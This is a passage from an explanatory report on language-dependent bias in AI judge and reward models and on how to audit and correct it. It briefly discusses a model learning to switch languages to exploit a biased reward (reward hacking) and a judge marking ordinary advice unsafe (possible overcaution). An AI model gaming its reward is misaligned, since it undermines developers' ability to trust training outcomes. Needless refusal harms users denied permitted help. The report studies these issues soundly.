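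Most of this gain follows from the arithmetic. After double centering, the difference between any two judges is the same in every language, so *τ* has to be 1 on the tasks used to calculate the corrections. The result for new tasks shows that a judge's scoring tendencies in a language carry over to them. It can't show that the corrected scores are more accurate, since the shared order may be wrong. Subtracting the same amount from every judge's score in a language leaves *τ* at 0.650 because it doesn't change the judges' order.

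The researchers also picked the highest-scoring judge in each language and checked the choice against a reference ranking from the left-out tasks. The choice matched the reference 68.5% of the time with raw scores and 100% of the time with corrected scores. The 100% result is weaker than it sounds because the reference ranking had also gone through double centering. It means that Gemini had the highest average across languages in both sets of tasks, and a developer who followed it would be choosing the most lenient judge.

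### Agreement with human preferences

The researchers also tested the correction on a separate dataset, the translated answer pairs in Gureja and colleagues' M-RewardBench. Five of the judges gave each answer in 1,500 pairs a single score from 1 to 5, in each of seven languages. The researchers then ranked the judges by how much higher they scored the answer that people preferred. This is closer to a measure of skill, because giving both answers higher scores doesn't improve a judge's rank. With the correction, the average *τ* rose from 0.430 to 0.900.

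The corrected order was DeepSeek, Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Gemini. For software, the corrected order of the same five was Gemini, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Sonnet and DeepSeek, so nine of the ten pairs are reversed. The tasks and instructions were different, and the researchers warn against comparing the two sets of results. Still, one would expect this reversal if the software ranking mostly measured leniency, because a judge that scores nearly everything highly gives good and poor answers similar scores.

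For a sample of 100 pairs per language, the researchers averaged the five judges' score differences and checked whether the average favoured the answer that people preferred. It did for 68.7% of the pairs before the correction and 76.6% after, a gain of 7.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.0 to 9.9).

In principle, this is much stronger evidence than the rise in *τ*. The human preferences don't depend on the judges' scores, so double centering doesn't automatically improve agreement with those preferences.

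However, it is hard to see how the correction could have produced the gain. Within a language, the amounts it adds and subtracts cancel out across the judges, so their average doesn't change. In the invented example, the two judges' average in English is (80 + 50)/2 = 65 before the correction and (70 + 60)/2 = 65 after it. The average of five judges' score differences doesn't change either, so together the judges should favour the same answers as before, and agreement should have stayed at 68.7%. Mahmood and colleagues point out that the corrections sum to zero but don't explain how agreement then rose.

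They may have weighted the judges unequally without saying so. Ties are another possible explanation. If every judge gives both answers a 5, the average difference is zero, which counts as disagreement with the human preference. A rounding error in the corrected scores could turn that tie into agreement. Until someone finds the reason, the 7.9 points are weak support for the correction.

### Missing scores, wide margins and lost expertise

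Double centering needs a complete set of scores, from every judge on every task in every language. If judge A had scored only the easier tasks in Spanish, its Spanish average would be too high and the correction would be wrong. The researchers estimate that the three added languages cost only about $55 in model usage fees. But a language outside the set gets no correction. When the researchers left out one language at a time and corrected only the other seven, the average *τ* between the omitted language and the rest rose from 0.649 to just 0.740.

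With 55 tasks, the corrections also have a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The largest correction adds 20.6 points to GPT-4o's Spanish scores, which is well outside that margin. The 11.8 points subtracted from its English scores also exceed the margin, but the 8.4 points subtracted from GPT-5.4's Swahili scores do not. The margin is conservative because it is meant to cover all 48 combinations of judge and language at once. For a single combination chosen in advance, it is about 5 points. Both figures assume that the random errors follow a bell curve and are equally large for every judge and language, which the researchers doubt is true of real judges.

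The margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it would take about 220 tasks. The researchers recommend at least three judges and 30 tasks, but with 30 tasks the margin for all 48 combinations would be between 13 and 14 points.

A more precise estimate wouldn't show whether a correction is justified. Suppose one judge reads Arabic better than the others and so notices more faults in the programs when the requirements are in Arabic. Its Arabic scores would be unusually low, and double centering would raise them. The researchers acknowledge this risk and advise using the method only when the aim is a single ranking of judges for all languages. Where a judge may have real expertise in one language, they suggest comparing results with and without the correction.

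GPT-4o may be such a case if its strictness about evidence in Arabic was justified. Double centering across only the five original languages would add about 12 points to its Arabic scores and subtract about 7 from its English ones.

Those amounts would also be wrong for some kinds of requirement. GPT-4o accepted 78% of the requirements about training a model in English but only 12% in Arabic. For requirements about loading data, it accepted more in Arabic (66%) than in English (46%). Applying the same correction to both kinds would narrow the first gap but widen the second from 20 points to about 38.

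## Decisions that depend on the score

A developer comparing judge models may only need to know how they rank, but a scholarship committee acts on each applicant's score, so a modest score gap between languages can change many of its decisions.

### From half a point to a different outcome

Suppose an evaluator's scores for English essays follow a bell curve with a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the committee accepts every essay that scores above 4:

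P(accepted) = 1 − Φ((4 − 3.5) / 1) ≈ 31%

If Spanish essays are equally good but the evaluator gives each an extra 0.5 points, their mean is 4 and 50% pass. These numbers are invented, but the shift is realistic. With equal numbers of essays in each language, it would account for about 6% of the variation in scores, compared with the average of 4.4% that Zhou and colleagues found in reward models.

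If the committee can fund everyone above the cut-off, the English applicants lose nothing directly. But suppose it can fund only 62 of 200 applicants, 100 in each language. Without the bonus, it would accept 31 from each. With the bonus, the 62 highest scores belong to about 40 Spanish essays and 22 English ones, so about nine English applicants lose their places even though their own scores haven't changed.

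Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment guidelines, a selection procedure is suspect if one protected group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to set its audit thresholds. The English selection rate here is 62% of the Spanish rate with the fixed cut-off and about 56% with limited places. The rule covers groups defined by traits such as ethnicity, so it would apply to a gap between languages only if that gap also led to different selection rates for such groups.

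Zhou and colleagues measured acceptance gaps on benchmark answers. It is plausible that an applicant has lost a scholarship because of such a gap, but their study doesn't show it.

### Judging whether an answer is safe

Developers also use judge models to check whether a chatbot's answers are safe. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, a May 2026 study conducted for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, tested how stable these checks are when an answer is translated or reworded.

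The study covered two types of harm. One comes from automated decisions and advice in regulated fields, such as assessing someone's creditworthiness. The researchers tested this type with 300 questions, made up of 50 originals and five versions of each with different names and places. They used 56 questions to test the other type, which is more overt and includes violence, extremism, self-harm, harm to children and crime.

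GPT-4o mini answered every question, and Google Translate turned the questions and answers into French, Arabic, Persian, Hindi and Telugu. GPT-4o mini also reworded each English answer about decisions and advice in ten ways, for example by making it more formal, more cautious or much shorter. The researchers skipped this step for answers about overt harm because most were refusals or standard disclaimers.

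Six judges then answered six yes-or-no questions about each answer. The table shows how often two versions of an answer got different verdicts, averaged over the judges and calculated from the study's agreement rates.

| Question to the judge | Decisions and advice, translated | Decisions and advice, reworded in English | Overt harm, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model refuse? | 0.2% | 0.8% | 3.4% |
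| Is the answer safe? | 6.2% | 7.4% | 6.6% |
| Is it helpful? | 5.6% | 10.0% | 6.2% |
| Does it give enough warnings? | 7.4% | 12.9% | 11.1% |
| Does it explain its decision? | 10.7% | 30.8% | 9.4% |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 6.0% | 8.0% | 20.1% |

For decisions and advice, rewording changed more verdicts on every question than translation did, partly because rewording altered the answers more. An answer cut to one or two sentences may lose its explanation, so a good judge should change its verdict on the explanation. A stronger endorsement of a loan applicant may also be less safe than a cautious one.

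Some of these changes are probably variation between runs of the same prompt. The judges ran at their default temperature settings, which usually allow replies to vary, and the study reports no repeat runs to measure this variation.

The averages also hide large differences between judges. This table covers only the question of whether an answer is safe.

| Judge | Decisions and advice, translated | Decisions and advice, reworded in English | Overt harm, translated |
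|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.0% | 15.2% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.8% | 22.1% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3.3 | 1.9% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Command-A | 1.3% | 1.6% | 5.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 1.3% | 1.8% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0% | 1.1% | 15.4% |

GPT-4o mini's 0.0% is less impressive than it looks because the model gave every answer about decisions and advice the same safety verdict in all six languages, and it had written those answers itself.

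When a judge's verdict changes in another language, the new verdict may be the right one. In one example, a chatbot predicted a credit score of 700 to 750 for a woman in Nairobi without adding a warning. Gemini rated the English answer safe, but rated the Hindi translation unsafe because it lacked a warning. A human reader agreed with the Hindi verdict.

#### Where the judges disagreed

For decisions and advice, changing the judge altered more safety verdicts than changing the language. Two judges given the same answer disagreed about its safety 21% to 26% of the time, depending on the language, with the most disagreement in English. The French and Persian figures are identical to the last digit, so one set is probably a copying error. For overt harm, the judges disagreed only 8% to 10% of the time.

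Most of the disagreement about decisions and advice involved Haiku, which called most of those answers unsafe on the grounds that an AI model shouldn't give advice in regulated fields. It agreed with the other judges only 45% of the time. Based on the study's averages, the other five agreed with one another about 93% of the time. Haiku seems to have applied a different but reasonable standard rather than misread the answers.

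Judges disagreed most about cultural sensitivity in answers about overt harm, where their verdicts differed 39% to 46% of the time. The question was vague. The researchers read Gemini's explanations for the other type of harm and found that it sometimes checked for local details and sometimes for discrimination or stereotypes.

The study's widest language gap came from Llama Guard, a model trained to flag unsafe text. It labelled 64% of the English questions about decisions and advice as safe, and 71% of the French, but only 30% of the Hindi and 32% of the Telugu. A company that blocked every flagged question would turn away people asking in Hindi about twice as often as people asking in English.

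The study measured inconsistent verdicts on prepared texts and didn't run the judges in a working product. Users could plausibly be harmed when a judge passes a dangerous answer or rejects a useful one, but the study didn't measure that harm.

### When scores train another model

A reward model's scores can also shape what another model learns. In a common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model in training writes several answers to one question, and a scorer rates each of them. Training then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. The strength of the push for answer *i* with score *r*ᵢ is

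*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of *r*) / standard deviation of *r*

If all the answers are in Hindi and each gets 4 extra points, the mean also rises by 4, so each answer stays the same distance from the mean. The bonus matters only when answers to the same question are in different languages. Suppose a model writes four equally good answers, three in English that score 5 and one in Hindi that scores 9. The mean is 6, so training pushes the model towards the Hindi answer and away from the English ones. Over many questions, the model could learn to switch languages to score higher.

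Zhou and colleagues warn of this, but they inferred it from their scores and didn't train a model to test it. A brief search found no training experiment that did. They also scored Hindi answers to Hindi questions, which doesn't show how a reward model would score a Hindi answer to an English question. It might mark that answer down by more than the bonus.

The favoured language might also vary between models. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) found that reward models scored inconsistently across prompt languages, and it interpreted two of the models as biased towards English and one as biased towards Chinese.

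A fixed cut-off could do damage even without any switching. Some developers use a reward model to select training examples. If they apply the same cut-off in every language, they will keep more flawed answers in the languages where the model scores generously. This too is an inference.

Training can change the language a model reasons in even when nobody intends it. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) trained small models on translated maths problems and rewarded them only for correct answers. After Llama 3.2 was trained on the Ukrainian problems, its accuracy rose from 54% to 71%, while the share of Ukrainian words in its reasoning fell from 83% to 0.3%. It now reasoned almost entirely in English, the language in which it solved more problems. An extra reward for staying in Ukrainian almost completely prevented the switch but somewhat reduced accuracy.

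In that experiment, English earned more reward because it led to more correct answers, not because the scorer favoured it. The result supports the general mechanism but doesn't show that a biased reward model would have the same effect. Another model, Qwen 2.5, kept reasoning in Ukrainian when trained on the same Ukrainian problems. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) also reports that the effects of this kind of training depend heavily on the model and the language.

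If a biased reward favoured answers in the wrong language, quality would probably suffer. *CroCo* (2026) trained a model on pairs of answers in which the preferred answer was in a different language from the question. Results fell in six of seven languages, with the largest drop, 4.7 points, in French.

A scorer can also withhold rewards for correct answers in some languages. *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (Zhou, Jiang and Zhou, 2026) studied a program that accepts a maths answer only if it matches the reference exactly. The program rejected 64% of Qwen3-8B's correct Japanese answers but only 12% of its correct English ones, nearly always because the model had put the Japanese answer in angle brackets. For two other models, the program rejected correct answers most often when they were in English.

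When the researchers trained a model with this checker, the model got 50 of 68 test answers right, up from 44, and improved in English, Japanese and Chinese. The gap between the checker's highest and lowest error rates across the languages grew from 42 to 50 percentage points, but this did no visible harm to the model's results. With only 68 answers, the test could easily have missed slower progress in one language.

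### Screening job applicants

Employers use scores with cut-offs in hiring, and may receive applications in several languages. A difference in scores between languages is legitimate if the job requires a particular language. Otherwise, it may amount to indirect discrimination. *conSultantBERT* (2021), which describes a job-matching model for a multinational company, warns that the language of a CV can act as a proxy for nationality.

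The best-known evidence on hiring bias comes from audits that submit matched applications differing in one trait, such as the applicant's name. Several searches found no audit that submits the same CV in several languages and compares the scores.

*Invisible Filters* (Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2025) is more about culture than language. The researchers recorded video interviews in English with 100 Indian students and 100 job seekers in the UK and Ireland. Software transcribed the interviews, the researchers removed names and places, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash rated the transcripts from 1 to 5. On the scales where the groups clearly differed, median scores were 2 to 2.75 for the Indian transcripts and 2.75 to 3.25 for those from the UK and Ireland.

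Rao and colleagues then controlled for features such as sentence length, readability and variety of vocabulary. The UK transcripts still scored 0.44 points higher for hireability and 0.83 points higher for storytelling. Changing the names in the Indian transcripts to suggest a different gender, caste or region had no robust effect. The ratings therefore seem to depend on what the candidates said or how they said it.

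This is only indirect evidence of a language gap, because both groups used the same language and gave different answers. The Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23, while half of the UK group were 30 or older and may have had more work experience. The UK participants were also native English speakers. The transcription software can be less accurate with non-Western accents, although a manual check found that most errors involved names. A fair recruiter might also have scored the UK candidates higher, and the analysis doesn't compare the AI ratings with recruiters' ratings.

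Other studies each test a part of the problem:

- **A language listed as a skill.** *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) compared CVs that were identical except for one line naming the languages the applicant spoke. Outcomes differed by language across 98 jobs, none of which had an explicit language requirement. The language of the CV itself stayed the same.
- **Different wording.** In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026), rewriting CVs without changing the applicants' competence reversed many screening decisions. Translation also changes wording, so an audit would need to separate the two effects.
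- **Reading accuracy.** *JobResQA* (2026) found that large models answered questions about CVs and job advertisements better in English and Spanish than in German, Italian or Chinese. A model that misreads a CV may well score it wrongly, but the study didn't ask for hiring scores.
- **Searching in two languages.** Laosaengpha, Tativannarat and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Language Bias in Cross-Lingual Job Retrieval*, searched a mixed list of Thai and English job titles. One text-matching model favoured titles in the language of the search. A recruiter who used it with an English advertisement might overlook Thai CVs, though the study tested only titles.

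Two recent projects came close to the missing test. *Overview of the TalentCLEF 2026* (Gasco, Fabregat and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to rank English and Spanish CVs. The contest included English job advertisements paired with Spanish CVs, but it never ranked CVs in both languages together, and its bias test covered only gender. Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, varied five protected traits, including language, in computer-written CVs. Score changes stayed within their tolerance for every variant, although some rank changes were borderline.

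These studies measured unequal scores for Indian and UK transcripts, as well as the effects of a CV's wording and of the languages it lists. None measured whether an applicant has lost a job because of the language she wrote her CV in, though that is plausible.

### The person who sees only one version

If the evaluator is too generous in Hindi, the bakery owner may sign a lease based on a forecast with no source. If it is too harsh in English, she may give up on a sound plan. Neither outcome has been measured. In either case, she would have little reason to suspect the language, because she sees only one grade and one set of comments.

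Students appeal when they think a grade is too low, as they did after Estonia's national exam, but few people contest one that is too high. An evaluator that is too generous in one language could therefore go unnoticed for longer than one that is too strict.

Some of the people affected may have correct scores. The nine English applicants who lost their scholarships got the scores their essays deserved, so a review of their essays would find no mistake. The error was in the Spanish applicants' scores, which the English applicants could not see.

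### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to evaluate students' learning outcomes or to screen and evaluate job applicants. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, check their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, document how accurate the systems are, and design them to allow for human oversight.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's summary of the published text, *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The new date applies to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and education (HaystackID, *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock keeps ticking*). The EU made the change in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which it published in its Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and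 which took effect three days later (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

The Act's high-risk requirements do not explicitly include tests across languages. A regulator could still argue that the duty to check for bias implies them, since the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination based on language. Technical standards, which are meant to turn the legal requirements into concrete procedures, may make the duty more specific, but they were still being developed when the EU approved the delay, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

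Much of the feedback people get from AI will probably remain outside these rules. Whether the rules apply depends on a system's intended purpose, so they would cover a tool sold to schools for marking exams, but usually not a general-purpose chatbot that someone asks about her business plan.

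## Testing an AI evaluator and correcting its language gaps

A school or company can rarely learn from published research whether its own evaluator has a language gap. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* searched a large archive of language-technology papers and found 650 that mention judge models. Only 49 of them also mentioned multilingual work or lower-resource languages in the title or abstract, and only 33 of those used an AI model to evaluate something. The search will have missed papers that only name a specific language, but the share is small even allowing for those.

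Of the 33 papers, 23 compared the judge with human verdicts or known answers in at least one language. Two checked only whether the judge's verdicts were consistent with each other, and eight did neither, including three that judged work in languages such as Nepali and Yoruba. Some of the 23 made that comparison where it was least needed. For example, one built a judge for conversations in five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English.

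### A public test in 122 languages

Public test sets cover part of what these papers left out. *MM-Eval* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 evaluators, all now old, on nearly 5,000 pairs of answers in 18 languages. Much of the material came from native speakers, to avoid the faults of wholesale translation. On average, the evaluators picked the better answer 67% of the time according to the paper's table, or 68.9% according to its text. Guessing would give 50%.

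A second part of the test uses parallel texts in 122 languages. The evaluators scored intact reading exercises and jumbled ones, which combined a passage, question and answers from different exercises. In languages with less text available, intact exercises scored lower and jumbled ones scored higher, as one would expect if the evaluators were missing both strengths and flaws. Zhou and colleagues' experiment couldn't show this pattern, because they averaged scores only for flawed answers.

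Son and colleagues summarise the result in an index. For each language *i*, they take the gap Δ*ᵢ* between the average scores of the intact and jumbled versions, and divide it by the largest gap in any language:

index = average of Δ*ᵢ* / Δ(largest)

If the two versions score 4.5 and 2.5 in English but 4.3 and 3.5 in Hindi, the gaps are 2.0 and 0.8, and the index is (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7. If the Hindi versions instead scored 5.0 and 3.0, the index would be a perfect 1, even though both scored half a point higher than in English. That half point could affect who passes at a school with a fixed pass mark. Models from OpenAI had an index of about 0.8 or more, while open models generally did not exceed 0.6.

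### Choosing and translating the work

Suppose a school uses a judge model to grade essays from 1 to 5 in English and Spanish. To test the judge, the school should use real essays from its own students, with names removed, and include weak, average and strong ones. It should compare scores within each of these groups as well as overall, because if the judge scores strong Spanish essays 0.4 points too low and weak ones 0.4 points too high, the average difference can be zero. It also helps to include many essays near the pass mark, where a small gap can change whether a student passes.

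Half of the essays should be English originals and half Spanish originals, each translated into the other language. This separates the effect of language from any bonus or penalty for translationese. Suppose the Spanish version scores 0.5 points higher when the original was English, and 0.1 points higher when the original was Spanish. If the translation bonus is the same in both directions, then:

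language gap = (0.5 + 0.1)/2 = 0.3
translation bonus = (0.5 − 0.1)/2 = 0.2

Someone who reads both languages well should compare each translation with its original, mainly to check that it keeps the original's mistakes. A human or machine translator may accidentally fix a clumsy sentence or a broken argument.

In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) had professional translators correct a machine-translated test in Spanish and Basque. They found that the corrections didn't systematically favour some judges over others, so raw machine translation may be good enough for choosing between judges. It is riskier for measuring a language gap, because a bad translation that lowers every judge's Spanish score by 0.3 points would leave their ranking unchanged but be indistinguishable from a real language gap.

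### Changing one setting at a time

The school then submits each essay in several arrangements, so that it can tell which change affects the grade.

| Arrangement | Essay | Instructions and rubric | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | English | English | English |
| Only the essay changes | Spanish | English | English |
| Only the instructions change | English | Spanish | English |
| Only the comments change | English | English | Spanish |
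| Everything changes | Spanish | Spanish | Spanish |

With 100 essays and three runs of each arrangement, this takes 1,500 requests. The last row matters because it matches how a Spanish-speaking student would normally use the tool. If the effects of the single changes add up to 0.4 points but changing everything at once adds only 0.1, the settings affect one another. For instance, the judge might do worse when the rubric and the essay are in different languages.

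*Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) used a similar design for models that check answers, varying the language of the question, the answer and the checking request separately. Changing only the language of the checking request gives the cleanest comparison, because the answers stay identical. However, only 61% of a sample of answers were in the language the researchers had requested. A school that asks for comments in Spanish should check that they are in Spanish before it counts the result.

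### Repeating each request

The school should run each request at least three times, using its everyday settings and a fresh conversation each time so that the judge can't see its earlier grades. Without these repeats, the school can't tell a language gap from the ordinary variation between runs, which can be large. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent of three judges on a set of chatbot conversations gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. When three runs don't all agree, at least two of the three possible pairs differ, so two runs disagreed 26% to 39% of the time on average, even though the language hadn't changed.

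Average scores vary less than single verdicts, but they still vary. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for models used in public administration, had GPT-4o mini grade samples of 200 items ten times. The uncertainty in the average scores was small, but about as large as the typical difference between neighbouring models in the ranking.

Repeating a request shows how much a judge's verdicts vary but does little to correct its mistakes. When Fu and Lu took the majority verdict of several runs in the same language, a small judge's accuracy on questions about cause and effect rose only from 58.6% to 59.0%. A judge can give the same wrong verdict every time, which is why *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports agreement between runs separately from agreement with people.

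### A worked example with 100 essays

Suppose the school compares the Spanish and English versions of 100 essays, with only the language of the essay changed. For each essay, it subtracts the English score from the Spanish one. The mean difference is 0.30 points and the standard deviation of the differences is 0.90. The 95% interval is

0.30 ± 1.96 × 0.90/√100 ≈ 0.30 ± 0.18

or about 0.12 to 0.48. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, but the true gap could be a minor nuisance or nearly half a point.

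Using the same essays in both languages makes the test more precise. If the school had compared 100 Spanish essays with 100 unrelated English ones, and scores in each language had a standard deviation of 1, the interval would have run from about 0.02 to 0.58. The measured gap would also have included any real difference in quality between the two groups.

Adding essays narrows the margin of error more than scoring each essay repeatedly. Suppose a single score varies between repeat runs with a standard deviation of 0.4. That variation contributes 2 × 0.4² = 0.32 of the total variance of the differences, 0.90² = 0.81. Averaging three runs per version would cut the contribution to about 0.11 and narrow the margin from 0.18 to 0.15, while tripling the number of essays would narrow it to 0.10. However, extra runs add only model usage fees, whereas 200 more essays need 200 more checked translations.

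A company that tests many languages will also get false alarms. If it compares ten languages with English and none has a gap, the chance that at least one 95% interval will exclude zero is still very roughly 40%. The company should retest any language that appears to have a gap before acting.

#### Flips

Suppose that in paired comparisons, the judge's preference flips in 14% of pairs when the language changes and in 9% when the same request is run again. Only the 5 percentage point difference suggests a language effect. The 9% should be the average of the repeat rates in the two languages, because the judge may be less consistent in one of them.

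The excess is not simply the share of pairs that language affects. Say that for one pair of essays, the judge prefers the first with probability *p* in English and *q* in Spanish. If there are no ties and each run is independent, the expected difference between the two rates is

flips between languages − average flips on repetition = (*p* − *q*)²

An average of 0.05 could mean that the judge reverses its choice completely in 5% of pairs and judges the rest the same regardless of language, or that language shifts the probability by about 22 percentage points in every pair (0.22² ≈ 0.05). The school can tell these apart only by running each pair many times.

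The excess is also uncertain. With 100 pairs, its 95% interval runs from roughly −4 to 14 points, so there may be no language effect. With 400 pairs and the same excess, the interval would be about 1 to 9 points.

### Human grades for a subset

The 0.30-point difference doesn't show which score is right. To find out, the school could have teachers grade perhaps 40 of the 100 essays in both languages. No teacher should see both versions of an essay, see the judge's scores, or know which version is the original. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages* took similar precautions when checking its own judge. It chose the sample without reference to the judge's scores, hid the judge's verdicts from the reviewers, and locked the human ratings before comparing them with the judge's.

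If the judge averages 3.2 in English and 3.5 in Spanish while the teachers average 3.5 in both, the English scores need correcting. If the teachers instead score the Spanish versions 0.1 points higher, only 0.2 points of the judge's 0.3-point gap need explaining. With 40 essays and the same spread of differences as before, the margin of error is about 0.28 points either way, so a subset of this size can reliably show only large differences. The teachers may also have different standards in the two languages, so they should first agree on grades for a few practice essays, preferably with a bilingual colleague.

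### Comparing written comments

Scores don't show what a judge told each student or business owner. To compare comments, a tester can add four known mistakes to the bakery plan and collect the judge's comments on the English and Hindi versions. People who don't know which version each comment is about then record what the comment contains. The counts in this table are invented.

| What the coders record | Comment on English plan | Comment on Hindi plan |
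|---|---|---|
| Planted mistakes found, out of 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Mistakes described as serious | 2 | 0 |
| Criticism of faults that aren't there | 0 | 1 |
| Praise for real strengths | 1 | 2 |
| Praise for strengths that aren't there | 0 | 1 |
| Advice specific enough to act on | 3 | 1 |

The Hindi comment here is warmer, but the bigger problem is that the owner would miss a mistake, wouldn't learn that another was serious, and might waste time fixing something that was fine.

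The table has rows for invented faults and strengths because judges sometimes invent them. Son and colleagues found that Prometheus 2, an open judge model, gave an intact reading exercise a 5 in English, calling its question clear and focused, but a 1 in Malayalam, saying the question was disconnected from the passage. It gave a jumbled exercise a 1 in English but a 5 in Amharic, praising how well the passage supported the question. A coder who only counted criticisms and compliments would have missed that the Malayalam criticism and the Amharic praise were false.

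The coders' job is easiest if the judge writes all its comments in English and the tester removes remarks such as "your Hindi is clear". If Hindi speakers normally get comments in Hindi, the tester should collect those too and have them translated into English. Translated wording can reveal the original language, so the tester should also have the English comments translated into another language and back. Translation may also make differences in politeness harder to see, so a few Hindi speakers should read the original comments and say what they would change in the plan. If a gently worded warning still leads them to look for a source for the forecast, the gentle wording has done no harm.

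At least two people should code each comment. They should also code comments from repeated runs, because a judge's comments may cover the rent in one run and the forecast in the next, even in the same language.

### Damaging a good answer on purpose

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) also uses known mistakes to test judge models, but it is cheaper because it needs no human grades. It takes a good answer, damages it, and asks the judge which version is better. It can drop sentences from the end, shuffle sentences, change numbers, delete names, or pad the answer with repeated sentences. Padding tests whether the judge mistakes length for quality.

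KC tried this on a small, compressed version of Qwen 2.5. He took ten answers in each of four languages, damaged each in all five ways at two levels of severity, and presented every pair in both orders, for 200 judgments per language.

| Language | Chose the undamaged answer | Same verdict in both orders | Chose the padded answer | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5% | 63% | 7.5% | 0.700 |
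| Hindi | 83.5% | 67% | 25.0% | 0.714 |
| Arabic | 77.0% | 64% | 17.5% | 0.695 |
| Swahili | 66.0% | 48% | 17.5% | 0.550 |

The reliability score combines accuracy *a*, agreement between the two orders *c*, and position bias *d*, which is the difference that an answer's position makes to how often it wins:

reliability = (0.6*a* + 0.4*c*) × (1 − 0.8|*d*|)

For Swahili, *d* was −0.08, so the score is (0.396 + 0.192) × 0.936 = 0.55. A further penalty applies only if the judge prefers padded answers more than half the time. In Hindi it preferred them 25% of the time, so the penalty does not apply, and Hindi has the highest reliability score. KC gives the difference between Hindi and Swahili as 23 points, but it is 16 points, or 23% of the Hindi score.

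KC suggests 0.65 as the minimum score for using a judge, and Swahili falls below it. He chose the weights and the minimum himself, and he acknowledges that ten answers per language are too few for stable estimates. He apparently drew different answers in each language, so some of the differences between languages may come from the texts. The damage may also be unequal across languages, because the program finds names partly by their capital letters, which Hindi and Arabic don't have.

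KC also concludes that in Swahili the order of the answers mattered more than their quality. But position changed an answer's win rate by only 8 points overall. Since he didn't repeat any request in the same order, the low agreement could also come from ties or from ordinary variation between repeated requests.

The test's main weakness is that it can't detect a constant shift in scores, a problem Zhou and colleagues warn about in all paired choices. A school can fix this by using parallel texts and having the judge grade each version separately. If both versions score higher in Spanish, the judge is more generous in Spanish, but if only the damaged version does, the judge is missing the damage.

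### Choosing a correction that fits the fault

A correction for one fault can leave another untouched, so the results of the audit should decide what to try.

| What the audit found | What to try | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| All scores in one language are too high or low | A separate offset, or graded examples | Needs reliable human grades |
| The judge misreads work in one language | Translate the work, or use a judge trained in that language | Lost style, or unreliable grading of new kinds of work |
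| A criterion assumes foreign facts | Adapt that criterion | Needs local experts, and scores become less comparable |
| Grades change on repetition | Average several runs | Each run costs as much as the first |
| Judges make different mistakes | Take a majority vote | Doesn't remove mistakes they share |
| Mistakes remain near the pass mark | Human review | Staff time |

Double centering is not in the table because it makes the ranking of several judges consistent across languages but does not show whether their scores are right.

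#### Translating everything into one language

If a judge reads English better than Spanish, one remedy is to translate every essay into English before grading. This adds one request per essay and removes any bonus the judge gives an essay for being in Spanish, but the judge then grades the translator's wording along with the student's ideas.

Mehrabi and colleagues used four judges to compare this method with others. The method's scores had an average correlation of 0.32 with human scores, compared with 0.42 when the judges graded the original text with English instructions. The highest correlation, 0.48, came from telling the judges to act as experts in the task and language, which adds almost nothing to the cost of grading.

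This was a hard test for translation, however. The only human scores for work outside English were for machine translations involving African languages, and translating a translation back into English hides the wording that the judge is supposed to assess. The result is a good reason not to translate essays when grading style, but it is much weaker evidence against translating a business plan, where the judge mainly has to notice errors such as an incorrect rent.

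Translation can also shift scores. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) had Gemma 3 rate how far other models' answers supported restricting people's rights, once in the original language and once in English translation. The ratings were mostly similar for languages with plenty of text. But ratings of the English translations showed more support for restrictions on average and were more often extreme. Without human ratings, we can't tell which set was more accurate.

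#### Rubrics and graded examples

The language of the rubric is easy to change, but the right choice depends on the judge. When Mehrabi and colleagues translated the instructions and rubric for the African-language texts, Gemma's correlation with human scores rose from 0.41 to 0.46 and Aya's fell from 0.33 to 0.22. Native speakers had checked only some of the translated instructions, so bad wording may explain part of Aya's fall. Someone with local knowledge has to rewrite a criterion that names the wrong emergency number, because translating it won't correct the number.

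Graded examples suit a judge that interprets the work correctly but marks it too generously or too strictly. The school adds a few essays to the instructions, with the grade a teacher gave each one. In Ghazawi and Simpson's experiment, such examples brought GPT-4's marks closer to the course director's, but all the exam answers were in Arabic, so we don't know whether examples would have narrowed a gap with another language. The examples make every request longer, and the school has to leave those essays out of later tests of the judge because its instructions already include their grades.

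#### Judges trained in several languages

Some developers train a judge model on graded work in many languages. In *M-Prometheus*, Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5 on examples in six languages. For the five languages other than English, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote tasks, five answers of different quality to each, and feedback in English. The English examples came from an earlier collection that GPT-4 had generated. The training data also included 80,000 graded translations.

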